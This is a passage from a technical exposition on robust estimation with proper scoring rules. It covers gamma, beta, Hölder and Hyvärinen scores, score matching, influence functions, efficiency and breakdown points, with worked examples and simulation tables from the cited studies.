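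A calculation at a = 1 shows how this happens. For an exponential distribution with rate λ, the gamma score is proportional to −√λ exp(−λy). If the data come from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the expected value of √λ exp(−λy) is √λ/(1 + λ), which peaks at 0.5 when λ = 1. But a single reading of 0.0001 contributes 42.9 to the sum when λ = 5,000. In a sample of 50, this raises the average at that rate to about 0.87, so a distribution with mean 0.0002 gets the best score even though it fits only one observation. The beta score avoids this because its integral term is λ/2, or 2,500 at that rate, which is far more than one observation can offset.

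With a normal model of unknown variance, the average gamma score in a sample falls without limit as the fitted curve narrows around a single observation, so the sensible estimate is only a local minimum. An analyst can find it by starting the search from a reasonable value or by setting a lower limit on the variance.

### Regression

In regression, the forecast f(y|x) depends on an input x, and the share of outliers may depend on x too. For instance, a sensor might fail more often in hot weather. The gamma-divergence can be extended to regression in two ways, and Kawashima and Fujisawa (2018), in *On Difference Between Two Types of γ-divergence for Regression*, found that they can give quite different results.

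Type 1, from Fujisawa and Eguchi, computes the gamma score separately for each observation and averages the results:

−(1/n) Σ f(yᵢ|xᵢ)^a / (∫ f(y|xᵢ)^(1+a) dy)^(a/(1+a)).

Type 2, which *Robust and Sparse Regression via γ-divergence* (2016) uses, averages the numerator and the integral separately, and only then divides:

−[(1/n) Σ f(yᵢ|xᵢ)^a] / [(1/n) Σ ∫ f(y|xᵢ)^(1+a) dy]^(a/(1+a)).

Let ε(x) be the share of outliers at input x. Under type 1, distant outliers multiply the expected score at each x by 1 − ε(x). Inputs with many outliers count for less, but the true parameter still gives the best score at every input, so it remains best overall. Under type 2, the factor 1 − ε(x) affects the numerator but not the denominator, so the two weight the inputs differently.

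The types agree if the integral is the same at every input, as in a regression with normal errors of constant variance. Type 2 also remains robust if ε is the same at every input. Kawashima and Fujisawa used logistic regression for their test because its integral, in a model for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, is the same at every input only in trivial cases. They generated samples of 1,000 with five input variables. They placed the outliers at extreme inputs where the true model made an outcome of 1 almost certain, and gave every outlier the outcome 0. The table gives the mean squared error of the coefficients over 100 samples.

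| Share of outliers | Type 1, a = 0.5 | Type 2, a = 0.5 | Type 1, a = 1 | Type 2, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| 20% | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.110 |
| 30% | 0.026 | 0.047 | 0.028 | 0.282 |
| 40% | 0.051 | 0.100 | 0.055 | 0.648 |

The denominator in type 2 penalises overconfident forecasts. Here the model is almost certain of the outcome at the outliers' inputs, so the outliers add a nearly constant amount to the denominator. This weakens the penalty for overconfidence on the clean data and pushes the fitted probabilities towards 0 and 1. Type 1 is safer when the share of outliers may vary, and it is also an average of proper scores.

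Wrong labels are a common example of such contamination, because people may mislabel some kinds of case more often than others. *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities* (2016) applies type 1 to this problem, so the analyst does not have to model how the mistakes arise. Its argument for robustness required a sufficiently large power, but Kawashima and Fujisawa later removed that requirement. The wrong labels still have to be improbable under the true model, which rules out errors in borderline cases, where either label is plausible.

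### How much the choice matters

Jones and colleagues compared the two methods on efficiency under a correct model as well as on robustness. Unlike Fujisawa and Eguchi, they concluded that the methods "perform quite similarly", and they found some relatively small advantages for the beta-divergence.

The two verdicts are compatible if outliers are rare. With 1% of distant outliers, the fitted variance in the normal example is 1.01 under the beta score and 1 under the gamma score, a difference that sampling error would hide in most studies. With 30% outliers, the beta score at a = 1 overstates the variance by 73%. An analyst who expects only occasional errors loses little by choosing the beta score and avoids the false minima near zero. The gamma score is preferable if a substantial share of the data may be bad, the bad data are far from the rest, and the spread matters.

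### Hölder scores

The beta and gamma scores belong to a larger family, which Kanamori and Fujisawa (2013), in *Affine Invariant Divergences associated with Composite Scores and its Applications*, call Hölder scores. The expected score has the form

S(f, g) = φ(z) ∫ f^(1+a) dy, with z = ∫ g f^a dy / ∫ f^(1+a) dy.

Here z is the estimate of the share of clean data, and equals 1 when f = g. The function φ can be any function with φ(1) = −1 that never goes below the curve −z^(1+a). Choosing the curve itself gives a score with the same minimiser as the gamma score. Choosing its tangent at z = 1, a − (1 + a)z, gives the beta score multiplied by a. Hölder's inequality again shows that the expected score is lowest at f = g.

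The family is distinctive because a change of units only multiplies the divergence by a constant, so the best-fitting distribution does not change. For example, converting the data from metres to centimetres leaves the ratio z the same and divides ∫ f^(1+a), and therefore the whole divergence, by 100^a. The same holds for shifts of origin and, with several variables, for any invertible linear transformation.

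Many proper scores lack this property. For example, the sum of the log score and the quadratic score is strictly proper, but converting the data from metres to centimetres divides the quadratic part by 100 and only adds a constant to the log part. The fit therefore moves towards maximum likelihood and becomes less robust. Kanamori and Fujisawa proved that, among smooth scores computed from one integral involving the data and one involving only the forecast, the Hölder scores and the log score are essentially the only ones that avoid this problem.

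Most Hölder scores are not averages of a penalty over the observations, which makes them unsuitable for regression. Those that are equivalent to such an average, under a smoothness condition, have the form

S(f, y) = (∫ f^(1+a) dx)^(κ/(1+a)) [1 − 1/κ − f(y)^a / ∫ f^(1+a) dx], with κ ≥ 1.

Setting κ = 1 gives the gamma score, κ = 1 + a gives a multiple of the beta score, and values in between give compromises between the two. Kanamori and Fujisawa showed that, for general models that meet some regularity conditions, only κ = 1 makes an outlier's influence on every parameter fade to zero as the outlier moves away. With the beta score, an infinitely distant outlier still affects the fitted variance because the correction still includes it.

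## The Fisher divergence and the Hyvärinen score

The beta and gamma scores need a normalised density. For many models of images, networks and other data with many components, an analyst knows the density only up to a constant factor, because computing the factor requires integrating over every possible outcome. Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, avoided computing this factor by comparing the slopes of log-densities instead of the densities. Multiplying a density by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm, which leaves the slope unchanged.

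### From slopes to a scoring rule

Let ℓ(y) = log f(y), with first and second derivatives ℓ′(y) and ℓ″(y). The Fisher divergence is half the average squared gap between the slopes of log g and log f:

D(g, f) = ½ ∫ g(y) [(log g)′(y) − ℓ′(y)]² dy.

For example, the log-densities of N(0, 1) and N(δ, 1) have slopes −y and −(y − δ). These slopes differ by δ everywhere, so the divergence is δ²/2.

The slope of log g is unknown, and estimating it from data would be harder than estimating g. Multiplying out the square shows that this is unnecessary:

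D(g, f) = ½ ∫ g [(log g)′]² dy − ∫ g (log g)′ ℓ′ dy + ½ ∫ g (ℓ′)² dy.

The first term does not involve f, and the last is an average under g. In the middle term, g (log g)′ is simply g′, so integration by parts gives

−∫ g′ ℓ′ dy = −[g ℓ′] + ∫ g ℓ″ dy,

where the square brackets denote the value at the upper end of the range minus the value at the lower end. If g(y)ℓ′(y) approaches zero at both ends, the bracket disappears and the middle term is also an average under g. The divergence therefore splits, and its scoring rule is the Hyvärinen score:

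S(f, y) = ℓ″(y) + ½ ℓ′(y)².

With several variables, the score is the sum of this expression over the coordinates of y. Statisticians often call the slope of a log-density the "score", so minimising the Hyvärinen score is known as score matching. Waghmare and Ziegel describe it as the basis of the score-based models behind many recent advances in machine learning.

The score is lowest where the forecast density has a sharp peak at the outcome, because ℓ′ is zero there and ℓ″ is strongly negative. The entropy is −½ ∫ g [(log g)′]² dy. If the divergence is zero, log f and log g have the same slope, so they differ by a constant, which must be zero because both densities integrate to 1. The score is therefore strictly proper for smooth densities that are positive everywhere and meet the boundary condition.

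Minimising the score can give wrong estimates when that condition does not hold. An exponential distribution with rate λ has ℓ′ = −λ and ℓ″ = 0, so its Hyvärinen score is λ²/2 whatever the outcome, and minimising it would give λ = 0 for any data. The derivation fails here because the density of the data does not fall to zero at y = 0, where the range ends.

### Models without a normalising constant

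Suppose that f(y) = q(y)/Z, where the analyst can compute q but not Z. Then log f = log q − log Z, and differentiating with respect to y removes log Z, so she can fit the model with the Hyvärinen score without computing Z.

Parry and colleagues give an example with selective recording. Readings come from N(θ, 1), but a reading y enters the dataset only with probability k(y). The density of the recorded readings is proportional to k(y) exp(−(y − θ)²/2), and its normalising constant depends on θ in a complicated way, so maximum likelihood usually has no closed-form solution. The slope of the log-density is (log k)′(y) − (y − θ). The average Hyvärinen score is therefore quadratic in θ, and its minimum is

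θ = (1/n) Σ [yᵢ − (log k)′(yᵢ)].

If k is the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−y)), high readings are more likely to be recorded. With θ = 0, the recorded readings average 0.41 in a large sample, and subtracting the average of (log k)′ brings the estimate back to 0.

The same simplification works for any exponential family, in which log f_θ(y) is linear in θ apart from the normalising constant. The average score is then ½θᵀΓθ − bᵀθ plus a constant, where the matrix Γ and the vector b are averages over the data. The best θ solves the linear equations Γθ = b.

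Hyvärinen used score matching to fit 200 image filters to patches of 8 × 8 pixels, with a model whose normalising constant is unknown. He also compared score matching with maximum likelihood on a four-dimensional model that separates mixed signals, for which both methods are available. With sample sizes from 500 to 16,000, score matching had slightly larger errors. It did slightly better when he generated the signals from a different distribution than the model assumed, but the signals contained no gross outliers.

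### Local rules of order two

The log score uses only the density at the outcome, but the Hyvärinen score also uses the first two derivatives at that point, which makes it local of order two. Parry and colleagues found a large class of proper local rules for every even order and none for odd orders. All the new rules can be computed without the density's normalising constant.

Ehm and Gneiting (2012), in *Local proper scoring rules of order two*, characterised the second-order rules by starting from the entropy. Take a concave function K and let the entropy be the average of K(ℓ′(y)) under f. The construction theorem then gives

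S(f, y) = K(ℓ′) − ℓ′ K′(ℓ′) − ℓ″ K″(ℓ′).

Choosing K(u) = −u²/2 gives the Hyvärinen score. K may also vary with y, which adds one more term. Adding a positive multiple of the log score keeps the rule proper but makes it depend on the normalising constant again. Under Ehm and Gneiting's smoothness conditions, every proper rule of order two on the real line has this general form. *Unbiased risk estimation and scoring rules* (2011) extends the construction to outcomes with several components.

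### No protection under a normal model

Jewson lists the Fisher divergence beside the beta- and gamma-divergences as an option for robust Bayesian inference. With a normal model, however, the plain Hyvärinen score gives no protection. For a normal density with mean μ and variance σ², ℓ′ = −(y − μ)/σ² and ℓ″ = −1/σ², so

S(f, y) = (y − μ)²/(2σ⁴) − 1/σ².

For any σ², the average score over the data is lowest when μ is the sample mean. If V is the sample variance, the average score is then V/(2σ⁴) − 1/σ², which is lowest at σ² = V. These are exactly the maximum likelihood estimates, whatever the sample size, and Hyvärinen showed that the same holds for several variables. The faulty instrument's readings therefore again give a centre of 1, and the 90/10 mixture gives N(0.5, 4.05), as before.

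For comparing forecasts, the Hyvärinen score can be even more sensitive than the log score, because it divides the squared error by σ⁴. If a normal temperature forecast has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees and misses by 2 degrees, its log penalty is about 199 and its Hyvärinen penalty is 19,900. Ehm and Gneiting found this problem in 23,691 temperature forecasts for the Pacific Northwest, each made by fitting a normal curve to the results of five runs of a weather model. The average log score was 21.4, compared with 2.5 for statistically corrected forecasts. The average Hyvärinen score, halved to match the definition used here, was 5,700, compared with −0.06 for the corrected forecasts. Five runs can agree closely by chance, which makes the fitted curve far too narrow.

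The result depends on the model. For Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, centred at 0 with scale 1, ℓ′ = −6y/(5 + y²), which approaches 0 far from the centre. The penalty is −1.2 at the centre and approaches 0 for distant outcomes, so it is bounded. With the normal model, the analyst has to change the score or how she averages it.

### Weighting the divergence

One remedy is to multiply the squared gap between the slopes by a weight w(y)² that is small for distant points. Barp and colleagues studied such weighted divergences in 2019, and Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023), in *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, used one to make Bayesian updating robust. The integration by parts now gives

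S(f, y) = w² (ℓ″ + ½ (ℓ′)²) + (w²)′ ℓ′.

Multiplying the Hyvärinen score by w² without adding the last term would give a rule that is not proper. The integral in the beta score is needed for the same reason.

A weight can also fix the boundary problem. For the exponential distribution, setting w² = y makes the problematic product zero at y = 0. The score becomes yλ²/2 − λ, and its average is lowest when λ is 1 divided by the sample mean, which is the maximum likelihood estimate.

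For robustness, Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026), in *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*, use

w(y) = (1 + d²)^(−1/ζ),

where d is the distance of y from a robust estimate of the centre, measured in robust standard deviations. Most earlier work set ζ = 2, so that w² = 1/(1 + d²).

In the faulty instrument example, the fit depends on ζ. Suppose the robust estimates of centre and standard deviation are 0 and 1, and the analyst fits both the mean and the variance of a normal curve. Maximum likelihood gives a mean of 1 and a variance of about 20. With ζ = 2, the weighted score gives a mean of 0.004 and a variance of 1.15. The variance is still too high because w² shrinks in proportion to 1/d² while (ℓ′)² grows in proportion to d², so the penalty for an outlier levels off above zero. With ζ = 1, the weight shrinks faster and the fitted variance is 1.00.

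The weight depends on the outcome, not the forecast, so the average score for an exponential family remains quadratic in θ. However, the analyst needs a sensible centre and spread before fitting the model.

Bharti and colleagues applied the weighted score to models that a computer can simulate but whose density has no usable formula. They first trained a neural network on simulated data to approximate the density for any θ, then updated the prior with the weighted score in place of the negative log-likelihood. They proved that a small contamination can have only a limited effect on the resulting posterior, whereas its effect is unlimited if the same network supplies an ordinary likelihood. For the type of network used in their first two tests, the proof requires ζ of at most 1.

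The first test used the g-and-k distribution, whose four parameters control location, scale, skewness and tail weight. Each dataset had 100 observations, of which about 10% were shifted down by 50. The table gives averages over 20 datasets. The error is the average squared distance between posterior draws and the true parameters, and coverage is the share of datasets in which the 95% posterior region contained the true parameters.

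| Method | Error | Coverage | Time per dataset, after any reusable training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with ordinary likelihood | 15.0 | 0% | 36 s |
| Explicit model of the misspecification | 3.8 | 0% | 38 s |
| Kernel score | 4.1 | 80% | 415 s |
| Weighted Hyvärinen score | 5.5 | 100% | 163 s |
| Weighted Hyvärinen score, exponential-family network | 6.1 | 100% | 5 s |

Two of the competing methods had smaller errors than the weighted score, but their posterior regions excluded the true parameter values too often. Coverage of 100% in 20 datasets is compatible with the intended 95%. The last method is fast because a quadratic score and a normal prior give a normal posterior, which can be computed without simulation.

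The second test used a simulated epidemic. In one variant, 5% of the records were missing half their cases, and in another, 10% had heavy-tailed noise. The exponential-family version was the most accurate and the fastest of the five methods compared. In the third test, 10% of the radio signals contained only noise. The ordinary likelihood badly underestimated one parameter, while both weighted versions stayed centred near the true values. In all three tests, the outliers were a minority and the bulk of the data formed a single group, as the weight is designed to handle.

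### Replacing the averages

In *Robust Score Matching*, Schwank, McCormack and Drton (2025) keep the Hyvärinen score but change how they average it. In an exponential family, the estimate depends on the data only through the averages Γ and b, and a single extreme observation can move an average arbitrarily far. They therefore divide the observations into K blocks, average within each block, and take the geometric median of the block averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them.

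Taking the median of each entry of Γ separately would be simpler, but the resulting matrix might not be positive semidefinite, and the quadratic function could then fall without limit. The geometric median is a weighted average of the block averages, with non-negative weights, so it keeps the function convex. The geometric median breaks down only if about half the blocks contain bad observations.

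If a share ε of n observations is bad, Schwank and colleagues recommend K = 4εn blocks, so that at most a quarter of them are affected. More blocks give more protection but also more bias, because the median of skewed quantities differs from their mean. For the faulty instrument with a known standard deviation of 1, the method reduces to taking the median of the block averages. With 5% of readings near 20, the rule gives blocks of five, and about 23% of them contain a fault. The estimate is then 0.17, compared with 1 for the plain average. This bias does not vanish in larger samples, so the consistency proof requires the number of bad observations to grow more slowly than the sample.

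They tested whether the method could find which pairs among 100 non-negative variables depend directly on each other, using a model whose normalising constant is intractable. In the contaminated datasets, they replaced 5% of the observations with draws from a Pareto distribution, most of which looked ordinary while a few were enormous. With 1,000 observations, the robust method did as well as ordinary score matching on clean data and clearly better on contaminated data. With only 80 observations, the difference was small because the task was already very hard without contamination.

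They also modelled monthly precipitation at 30 weather stations around the Alps, using 261 months of data and keeping the 45 strongest links. They counted links across the Alps as false because high mountains block clouds. Ordinary score matching found no false links in the original data. After they contaminated the data, the average percentage of false links was as follows.

| Share contaminated | Robust score matching | Ordinary score matching | Normal model |
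|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4 | 4.2 | 12.8 |
| 5% | 7.0 | 13.5 | 26.9 |
| 10% | 8.1 | 17.8 | 31.7 |
| 20% | 10.5 | 22.4 | 38.7 |

A random network would have about 42% false links. The robust method roughly halved the error of ordinary score matching, but it set K using the true share of bad data, which an analyst would have to guess.

### The log-cosh score

A third remedy is to choose another rule of order two. The Hyvärinen score is sensitive to outliers because K(u) = −u²/2 grows quadratically. Ehm and Gneiting propose K(u) = −log cosh u, which behaves like −u²/2 near zero but grows only linearly for large u. The rule is

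S(f, y) = ℓ′ tanh ℓ′ − log cosh ℓ′ + ℓ″ (1 − tanh² ℓ′).

This score is strictly proper because K is strictly concave. Under a standard normal forecast, the penalty is −1 at the centre and approaches log 2, about 0.69, for distant outcomes. In the temperature example, the overly narrow forecasts had an average penalty of 0.23 and the corrected ones −0.06, a far smaller gap than with the Hyvärinen score.

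The log-cosh score also works for the faulty instrument if the standard deviation is known to be 1, since the fitted centre stays at 0. But this depends on the units. If the readings are in metres and the analyst converts them to centimetres, the standard deviation becomes 100 and the slope at a faulty reading shrinks from 20 to 0.2, where log cosh is almost quadratic. The fitted centre is then 97 centimetres, nearly the ordinary mean of 100. The analyst should therefore first rescale the data by a robust estimate of their spread.

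Fitting the variance as well creates another difficulty. A curve centred on one observation has a penalty of −1/σ² at that observation and at most log 2 at each of the others, so the average score falls without limit as the curve narrows, just as the gamma score does.

### Well-separated clusters

Rules based on slopes can barely detect wrong weights on well-separated clusters, and none of these remedies addresses this. Suppose that half the data come from N(−5, 1) and half from N(5, 1), and that the forecast has the right two clusters but gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Near each cluster, the slope of the log-density depends almost entirely on that cluster's shape. The weights affect the slope only in the gap between the clusters, where there are almost no data. The KL divergence is 0.51, but the Fisher divergence is about 0.000008, so a slope-based rule would not reveal the error in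 any realistic sample.

If the density falls to zero between the clusters, the Hyvärinen score can be completely insensitive to how much probability each cluster has. Ehm and Gneiting give an example, adapted from Huber, of a family of two-part densities that differ only in the probability of each part. Their log densities have the same slope wherever the densities are positive, so the Fisher divergence between any two of them is zero and the score is not strictly proper.

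Bharti and colleagues therefore advise against their method when the likelihood has several well-separated peaks. An analyst who needs to estimate the relative sizes of distinct groups, such as two types of patient, should use a score that depends on the density itself.

### Comparing losses that are not probability models

The Hyvärinen score does not depend on the normalising constant, so it can be used even if the constant is infinite. Jewson and Rossell (2021) use it in *General Bayesian Loss Function Selection and the use of Improper Models* to choose between a normal model and a robust loss that does not correspond to any probability distribution.

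Their main example is Tukey's loss for regression. It is close to the squared error for small residuals and flat beyond a cutoff of κ standard deviations, so moving an observation further past the cutoff does not change the loss. If the loss is treated as a negative log-density, the density is exp(−loss). For Tukey's loss, this approaches a positive constant in the tails, so its integral is infinite. It can still describe relative probabilities. Observations near the centre behave like normally distributed ones, and all distant values are equally likely. The Fisher divergence compares these relative probabilities for pairs of points very close together.

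The analyst cannot choose κ by minimising the loss, because with the other parameters fixed a smaller cutoff always gives a smaller loss, and the best κ would be zero. The Hyvärinen score avoids this. With σ = 1, an observation near the centre contributes about −1 to the total, and one beyond the cutoff contributes nothing. Lowering the cutoff too far therefore loses the negative contributions of well-fitted observations, while raising it too far brings in outliers that fit badly. One degenerate solution remains, in which the curve fits a single observation and treats the rest as outliers. Jewson and Rossell exclude it by requiring that fewer than half the observations count as outliers. They then estimate the regression coefficients with the chosen loss and cutoff, so the fit is robust if the chosen loss is robust.

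They simulated 500 observations, 90% from N(0, 1) and the rest from a wider normal distribution centred at 5. The score selected κ = 5, close to the value with the smallest estimated error for the centre. They also checked whether the method would choose the normal model when that model was correct. It did so in 99% of datasets of 1,000 observations when the prior discouraged very large cutoffs, which make Tukey's loss almost identical to the squared error. With an ordinary prior, it still chose the wrong model in 11% of datasets of 100,000 observations.

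On real gene-expression data from 262 colon cancer patients, the score favoured the normal model, and the two methods gave very similar coefficients. On data from 192 patients with various cancers, where the residuals had heavier tails, the score strongly favoured Tukey's loss with κ = 4.12, and six of the 16 coefficients differed considerably between the two methods. An earlier criterion, also based on the Hyvärinen score, selected the normal model for both datasets. Jewson and Rossell suspect that outliers made its correction for overfitting unstable.

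## How the robustness of a fitted model is measured

The faulty instrument and the 90/10 mixture show how scoring rules respond to two sets of bad data. Statisticians also use measures that cover many cases. The influence function gives the effect on an estimate of a tiny share of data at any chosen point, and the breakdown point gives the smallest share of bad data that can make the estimate useless. Efficiency measures how much precision an analyst loses if the data turn out to be clean.

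### The influence function

Let s(y, θ) be the derivative of the penalty S(f_θ, y) with respect to θ. The expected penalty under g is lowest at the best-fitting parameter θ*, so the average of s(Y, θ*) over outcomes Y drawn from g is zero. Now move a share ε of the data to a single point y. The new best-fitting parameter θ_ε solves

(1 − ε) E[s(Y, θ_ε)] + ε s(y, θ_ε) = 0,

where E is the average under g. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

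K × (rate of change of θ_ε) + s(y, θ*) = 0,

where K is the average under g of the derivative of s with respect to θ. The influence function is this rate of change:

IF(y) = −s(y, θ*) / K.

With several parameters, s is a vector, K is a matrix, and K⁻¹ replaces 1/K. Dawid and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, but the sign is needed when the score is a penalty that the analyst minimises. A small share ε of data at y moves the estimate by about ε × IF(y).

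For a normal model with unknown mean μ and variance 1, the log score is (y − μ)²/2 plus a constant. Its derivative with respect to μ is s = −(y − μ) and K is 1, so the influence is y − μ, which grows without bound as y moves away from μ. With 5% of readings at 20, the formula gives a shift of 0.05 × 20 = 1, exactly the amount by which the faulty instrument moved the maximum likelihood estimate.

In the beta score only the term −(1 + 1/a) f(y)^a depends on μ, and its derivative is

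s = −C (y − μ) exp(−a(y − μ)²/2),

where C is a constant. If the model is correct, averaging the derivative of s gives K = C (1 + a)^(−3/2). The constant cancels, and

IF(y) = (1 + a)^(3/2) (y − μ) exp(−a(y − μ)²/2).

A reading's influence rises with its distance from the mean, peaks at 1/√a standard deviations and then falls towards zero. At a = 0.5, a reading five standard deviations away has an influence of 0.02, compared with 5 under the log score.

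Dawid and colleagues show that, for separable Bregman scores, which are built from a concave function φ, the influence is bounded if φ″(f_θ(y)) times the derivative of f_θ(y) with respect to θ stays bounded as y varies. For the log score, φ″(u) = −1/u, which grows without limit in magnitude as the density approaches zero. For the quadratic score, φ″ is constant, so the influence is bounded whenever the derivative of the density with respect to θ is bounded.

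A score can have a bounded influence function even if its penalty is unbounded. The CRPS of a normal forecast keeps growing as the outcome gets further away, but the rate of growth levels off at a constant. The influence function of the CRPS for the normal mean is √π (2Φ(y − μ) − 1), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal. Its size approaches 1.77 for distant readings and never falls as the distance grows. Fitting the faulty instrument's readings with the CRPS gives a mean of 0.09, which is much better than 1 but not quite 0.

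The influence function describes only the effect of an infinitesimal amount of contamination. At a = 0.5, a reading three standard deviations from the mean has an influence of 0.58. If 5% of the data are there, the predicted shift in the estimate is 0.029 and the true shift is 0.032. With 30% there, the predicted shift is 0.17 and the true shift is 0.38, because the outliers gain weight as the estimate moves towards them and pull it further.

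### The sandwich variance

The influence function also gives the precision of an estimate. In a sample, the estimate θ̂ makes the sum of s(yᵢ, θ̂) zero. Near θ*, this sum changes almost linearly with θ, so

0 ≈ Σ s(yᵢ, θ*) + nK(θ̂ − θ*).

Rearranging shows that the error θ̂ − θ* is approximately the average influence of the n observations. In large samples its variance is therefore V/n, where

V = E[IF(Y)²] = J/K² and J = E[s(Y, θ*)²].

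With several parameters, V = K⁻¹J(K⁻¹)ᵀ. The formula is called the sandwich because J sits between two copies of K⁻¹.

For the log score under a correct model, J equals K and V is 1/K, the smallest variance that a well-behaved estimator can have in large samples. Under a wrong model, J and K generally differ. For the faulty instrument, K is still 1 but J is the variance of all the readings, about 20. With 1,000 readings, an analyst who trusts the model would report a standard error of 0.03, while the sandwich formula gives 0.14. The sandwich formula gives the correct standard error, but the estimate still varies around 1.

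For other proper scores, J and K usually differ even when the model is correct. This affects confidence intervals based on how much the total score rises as θ moves away from its best value. With one parameter, the analyst can correct them by dividing the rise by J/K. Dawid and colleagues tested this correction on 30 observations of ten correlated normal variables, with only the correlation unknown. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true value 83.0% of the time at a = 1, 90.6% at a = 0.5 and 93.7% at a = 0.25. Intervals calculated directly from the sandwich variance contained it every time, so they were much too wide to be useful. With so few observations, the large-sample formulas are only approximate, especially at high powers.

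### What robustness costs when the data are clean

For the normal mean, averaging the square of the beta score's influence function gives

V = (1 + a)³ / (1 + 2a)^(3/2).

Maximum likelihood has V = 1, so the efficiency of the beta score is (1 + 2a)^(3/2)/(1 + a)³. The same method gives the efficiency for the standard deviation.

| Power a | Efficiency, mean | Efficiency, standard deviation | Extra data needed for the mean | Largest influence on the mean | Distance at which it occurs |
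|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (log score) | 100% | 100% | none | unlimited | none |
| 0.1 | 98.8% | 97.6% | 1.3% | 2.21 | 3.2 |
| 0.25 | 94.1% | 88.8% | 6.3% | 1.70 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 83.8% | 73.1% | 19% | 1.58 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 65.0% | 54.1% | 54% | 1.72 | 1.0 |

A small move away from the log score loses little efficiency. At a = 0.1, the analyst needs 1.3% more data to estimate the mean as precisely as maximum likelihood would, and no single point can have an influence above 2.21. The maximum influence is lowest at a = 0.5. Raising a from 0.5 to 1 reduces the influence of readings more than 1.3 standard deviations from the mean but increases the influence of closer ones. For comparison, the median has an efficiency of 64% and a maximum influence of 1.25, while the CRPS has an efficiency of 95.5%.

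A few bad readings can give maximum likelihood a higher variance than the beta score. With 5% of readings near 20, V is about 20 for maximum likelihood and 1.26 for the beta score at a = 0.5. Even one such reading in 2,000 raises the variance of maximum likelihood by about 20%, which cancels its advantage over the beta score.

The cost rises quickly when each observation has many components. For the mean of d independent normal variables with variance 1, the efficiency is

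[(1 + 2a)/(1 + a)²]^((d + 2)/2).

At a = 0.5, this is 49% with ten variables and 5% with fifty. At a = 0.1, it is 95% with ten variables and 81% with fifty. The weights of ordinary observations then differ greatly, as they did on Itaya and Hayashi's longer test.

One way to limit the loss is to score the components separately. *Fast and robust cross-validation-based scoring rule inference for spatial statistics* (Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin, 2024) does this for measurements at many locations. The method predicts each measurement from all the others, scores the prediction with a chosen one-dimensional rule, and picks the parameters with the best average score. In simulations, maximum likelihood estimates varied less than the method's estimates, but often only slightly. When the data contained outliers, a robust rule gave robust estimates and better predictions. For mean July temperatures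 in the contiguous United States from 1940 to 2023, the method was more than a hundred times faster than maximum likelihood and predicted better.

### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is the largest share of bad data an estimate can tolerate before some choice of bad data can push it to the edge of its possible range. For a mean, the edge is plus or minus infinity. A standard deviation can break down by growing without limit or by collapsing to zero. The ordinary average has a breakdown point of 0 because one sufficiently extreme reading can move it anywhere, while the median has a breakdown point of 1/2.

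Roy, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotic Breakdown Point Analysis for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators*, proved lower bounds on the breakdown point of estimates based on the beta score. For a power a of up to 1, the breakdown point is at least a/(1 + a), which is 9% at a = 0.1 and 33% at a = 0.5. For a normal mean with known variance, it is 1/2 at every power above zero if the outliers come from another normal distribution with the same variance. Neither figure depends on the number of variables. By contrast, the robust estimates of multivariate means and covariances that Maronna introduced in 1976 have a breakdown point of at most 1/(p + 1) with p variables, which is under 5% with 20.

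The proofs assume that the clean data follow the model exactly and that the outliers move entirely away from them. They also exclude a standard deviation that shrinks to zero. The bound a/(1 + a) further requires that the outliers be no more tightly concentrated than the model density that would have to fit them.

This last exclusion matters. Jana, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic breakdown point analysis of the minimum density power divergence estimator*, cite an older result by Basu and his co-authors for a normal model in which both the mean and the standard deviation are unknown. Its breakdown point is only a/(1 + a)^(3/2), or 8.7% at a = 0.1 and 27% at a = 0.5. An instrument that sticks at one value shows how this can happen. As the fitted curve narrows around the repeated reading, the other readings lose all their weight, and the average score approaches

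(2πσ²)^(−a/2) [(1 + a)^(−1/2) − (1 + 1/a)ε],

where ε is the share of identical readings. If ε is above a/(1 + a)^(3/2), the bracket is negative and the score falls without limit as σ approaches zero. With p variables, the same calculation gives a/(1 + a)^((p + 2)/2), which is only 4.4% for ten variables at a = 0.5. The protection that does not depend on the number of variables is therefore protection against scattered outliers. If the data may contain many identical readings, the analyst needs a lower limit on the standard deviation, as with the gamma score.

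A high breakdown point also does not guarantee a small error, because it only shows that the estimate stays finite. Suppose that 80% of readings come from N(0, 1) and 20% from N(5, 1), and that the analyst knows the standard deviation is 1. Maximum likelihood gives a mean of 1. The beta score gives 0.45 at a = 0.1 and 0.02 at a = 0.5, although both have a breakdown point of 1/2.

### Breakdown in simulated data

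To test these results, statisticians generate data from a model with known parameters, replace a share of the data with outliers, and fit the model by several methods. They repeat this hundreds of times for each share of outliers and compare the estimates with the true values. The errors depend on where the outliers are, so a simulation can miss the worst case.

Jana and colleagues extended the theory to regression with fixed inputs and ran simulations of this kind, with 500 datasets for each setting. In the simplest simulation, the true line had intercept 35, slope 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1.2. They drew 20 input values from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 20. The outliers followed another line, with intercept 50, slope 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The other simulations used the Michaelis-Menten curve, which describes the speed of enzyme reactions,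 a Poisson regression for counts, and an exponential regression for positive quantities such as lifetimes. The table gives the approximate share of outliers at which the median estimate broke down.

| Model | Maximum likelihood | a = 0.05 | a = 0.1 | a = 0.25 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0% | 10–15% | 25–30% | 45–50% | 45–50% |
| Michaelis-Menten | 0% | 5% | 15% | 35% | 40% |
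| Poisson | 0% | 45–50% | 45–50% | 45–50% | 45–50% |
| Exponential | 0% | 20% | not reported | 50–60% | 50–60% |

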